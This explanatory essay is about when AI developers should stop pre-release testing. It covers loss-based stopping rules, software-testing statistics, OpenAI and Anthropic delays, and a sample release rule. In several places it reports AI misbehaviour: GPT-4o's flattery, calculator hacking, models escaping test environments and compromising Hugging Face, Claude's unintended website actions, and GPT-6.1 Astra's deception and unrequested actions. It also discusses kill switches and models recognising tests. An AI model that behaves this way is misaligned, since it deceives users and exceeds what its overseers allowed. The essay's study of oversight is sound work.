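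If the model's weights will be downloadable, the company should test for five weeks. A loss ten times as large would add only four weeks, because each clean week roughly halves the chance of a fault. A rough estimate of the loss is therefore good enough for planning.

The quality of the tests matters more. If a week of tests had a 10% chance of finding the fault, even the first week would be worth only $1.8 million for the hosted model. The table also assumes that each week has a separate 50% chance of finding the fault, which requires new kinds of tests. Repeating the same evaluations, as Anthropic did with the new line in Claude Code's system prompt, adds almost nothing.

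A developer that has decided to stop testing still has to decide whether to release the model. After one clean week, the expected loss from releasing the hosted model is still 5.3% of $200 million, or about $10.5 million, and the benefits have to exceed that to justify release.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the company bears only a tenth of the $180 million and ignores the rest, the first week of testing is worth $0.9 million to it, so it will skip testing. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the company.

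The rule works poorly for catastrophes because nobody knows their probabilities well enough. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, its probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and the next round of testing has a 50% chance of finding the fault, that round is worth between $0.5 million and $500 million. For such risks, a fixed limit on the failure rate or on dangerous capabilities is more practical.

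### Stopping rules for ordinary software

Software companies faced this choice long before language models existed. In *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (1988), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows weighed the extra cost of fixing a bug after release against the cost of more testing. Their model starts with a fixed but unknown number of bugs. Testers find each bug after a random time and fix it without creating new ones. In a simple version, testers find each remaining bug at a rate of μ per day:

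1. By day t, the chance that testers have found any given bug is 1 − e^(−μt).
2. If they have found K bugs, the program started with about K/(1 − e^(−μt)), and about K/(e^(μt) − 1) remain.
3. In the next day, they should find about μ times the number remaining. If each early discovery saves c, another day is worth about cμK/(e^(μt) − 1).
4. They stop when that value falls to the cost of a day's testing.

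Suppose μ is 0.1, finding a bug early saves $10,000, and each extra day of testing costs $5,000. After 20 days, testing has found 50 bugs and about 7.8 remain, so another day is worth about $7,800. After 25 days, it has found 53 and about 4.7 remain. Another day is then worth about $4,700, which is less than it costs, so the company ships the program with about five bugs.

In this model, the number of bugs can only fall. That assumption fails for an AI system if updates, new tools and new uses keep adding faults. Suppose they add one fault a day. The number of faults then settles at ten, where testers find one a day and one new fault replaces it. At that level, another day of testing is worth $10,000, twice its cost, so testers who followed the rule would never stop.

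A developer can restore the assumption temporarily by freezing the release version before the final tests. It needs to keep testing after release, because faults start to accumulate again with the first update. Even during the freeze, fixing an AI fault is different from fixing an ordinary bug, because it usually means retraining the model, which can change its behavior elsewhere.

### The case for releasing sooner

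Critics of long testing can use this result to argue that if the system and its users never stop changing, a company that waits for behavior to settle will never release anything. The results of a six-month evaluation may also be out of date by the time it ends.

Real use also reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI recognized three such failures only once people were using the models: GPT-4o's flattery, calculator hacking, and a long-running model's disregard for restrictions. As models get better at recognizing tests, testers may learn even less from another week in the laboratory.

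Delay can hurt users when the new model is safer than the old one. OpenAI's October 2025 update raised the share of desired responses in conversations about suicide from 77% to 91%. Delaying it would have led to about 14,000 more inadequate answers for every 100,000 such conversations.

Rivals may not wait either. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a careful company spends six months on tests, its customers may switch to a less careful one.

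Finally, testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face were also being tested. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

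These arguments are serious, but most of them support better testing and shorter delays rather than skipping tests. A result that will be out of date in three months is still useful until then. A lead of a few months leaves room for two more weeks of tests. Every company can make the competition argument, so it supports common rules at least as much as it supports rushing.

The harm from tests is a reason to isolate them better. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break through its barriers. But a model without internet access may recognize a test more easily.

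### What learning from use requires

The argument that real use is the best test holds only if the company limits access at first, notices failures and can reverse the release. OpenAI met none of these conditions fully with its GPT-4o update, which reached everyone within a day. Even a first release to 1% of the estimated 500 million weekly users would have exposed about five million people to the update.

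But limited access alone would not have been enough, because users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the update. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced the same result.

A company can use the rule of three to choose the size of each stage. If a stage passes without a failure and the next is k times as large, the company should expect at most about 3k failures in the next stage. That means up to 30 failures if the stage is ten times as large, or up to 6 if it is twice as large. Smaller steps take longer, though, because going from 1,000 uses to 10 million requires 14 doublings but only 4 tenfold steps.

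The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. That arrangement makes it easy to know who has the model, but approved customers may differ greatly from later users.

A rollback can restore the old model, but it can't recover a file that an agent has published or undo advice that someone has followed. The company should test the rollback before it needs it. OpenAI said publicly in November that its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. According to EconoTimes, the most capable research models also stop if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. This is useful because a broken off switch might otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency.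 But stopping a research model is easier than replacing a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

In the invented example, suppose a staged release would reveal the fault after only $30 million of damage. Finding it before release would then save $10 million instead of $180 million, and the first week of tests would be worth only $0.5 million, so the company should start the staged release at once. But if monitoring had an even chance of missing the fault until everyone had the model, the expected damage would be $115 million and the week would be worth $4.75 million, close to its cost. A company that wants to test less therefore has to show that its monitoring and rollback work.

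### Testing time at OpenAI

Companies don't always shorten tests because of such a calculation. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model before its planned release. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only two months in.

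OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Both accounts could be accurate. Automation can compress a month of repeated runs into a day, but it does less to speed up the search for failures nobody has thought of. That search may be what took two months with GPT-4. The sources were anonymous, and the number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of its quality.

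A record of when testers made each serious discovery would be better evidence. The shorter schedule would probably be safe if these discoveries had become rare well before the end, but if testers were still making them in the final days, the evaluation ended too early. Dalal and Mallows used the same information to estimate how many bugs remained.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. The model had also become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security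 concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had decided that deception could block a launch, and this time it applied the rule. The delay seems to have been modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The company acknowledged that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases.

Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, because OpenAI hasn't said how much deception it would have accepted. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects comments from academics who welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez wanted independent oversight of such choices and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place.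 The successor's results on new tests therefore matter more than those on the old ones.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic delayed its model at an earlier stage. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

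Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. The release pause is closer to a stopping rule than the training delay is, because it makes release depend on a result. To make it a complete stopping rule, the company would need to set a required detection rate in advance.

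Anthropic's third measure is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment. The wait gives testers time to find problems before the model can influence its successors. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

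The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but notes that research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress. In that case, the group's model predicts a delay of about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work.

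Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 14-day and 60-day estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm either one.

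Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is consistent with the estimate of two to three days, because a company can lose much of its commercial lead while the field as a whole barely slows down. But it is hard to verify what Anthropic gave up, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have reached a natural break between training runs. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News, though other news may have contributed.

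The forecasts also measure only how long capabilities are delayed, while the safety benefit depends on how the company uses the time. Six weeks could improve safety a lot if engineers use them to secure the weights, but very little if they rerun tests that the model already passes.

### A sample stopping rule

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A release needs similar documentation. The sample below is for a hypothetical hosted assistant with a new tool for acting in users' email accounts. The company would fill in the document before seeing any results.

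| Part | Sample rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Test the exact weights, system prompt, tools and serving software that users will get | Strong evidence from documented failures |
| Precision | For unauthorized actions, use Wald's test with an acceptable rate of 0.01%, an unacceptable rate of 0.1% and 5% error rates | Mathematics for the number of runs, judgment for the rates |
| Elicitation | Include runs with the largest token budget available to customers | Good evidence for hacking, weaker for other tasks |
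| Forecast | Record predicted rates of misbehavior before release, and pause if an actual rate is over three times the forecast | Evidence from OpenAI's 60 forecasts, judgment for the factor of three |
| Rollout | Release to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with at least a week at each of the first two stages | Evidence for starting small, judgment for the sizes and times |
| Triggers | Retest after any change to the version, a serious incident, an effective new attack, or a 50% rise in a high-risk group's share of use | Evidence for the kinds of trigger, judgment for the 50% |
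| Expiry | Treat the verdict as expired 90 days after release | Judgment |
| Authority | Let one named person outside the product team stop the rollout alone, and require two people to restart it | A few cases, mostly judgment |

With these settings, the model passes the test for unauthorized actions after 3,270 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,560 runs to that requirement. If the planned release date arrives before the test has a result, the model has not passed. Without this rule, the model could be approved at the deadline even though the test was unfinished.

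The forecast check needs enough data to be fair. If the forecast implies ten cases in the first batch of conversations, 30 or more would almost never occur by chance, but if it implies one case, three or more would appear about 8% of the time even with a perfect forecast. The company should wait for a larger batch before judging rare behaviors, unless a single case is serious enough to stop the rollout. A limit of three times the forecast is twice OpenAI's median error, so it allows for ordinary forecasting errors but would still have caught calculator hacking.

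The expiry date has the least evidence behind it. Ninety days matches the shorter end of Anthropic's reporting schedule, but no study has established how quickly a safety result becomes outdated. A company could find out by repeating its release tests on the live product after 30, 60 and 90 days and comparing the results. The company may need to shorten the period as development speeds up. ABC News reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

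The case for giving one person the power to stop a launch rests mainly on a single example, the GPT-4o launch. A company that grants this power should record every halt and what the investigation found, so it can see whether the power does more good than harm.

Many of the numbers in the sample are judgments, and reasonable people would choose others. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls about blocking releases are probably unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment. Writing the numbers down beforehand prevents the company from choosing them to fit a launch date, though it doesn't make them correct.
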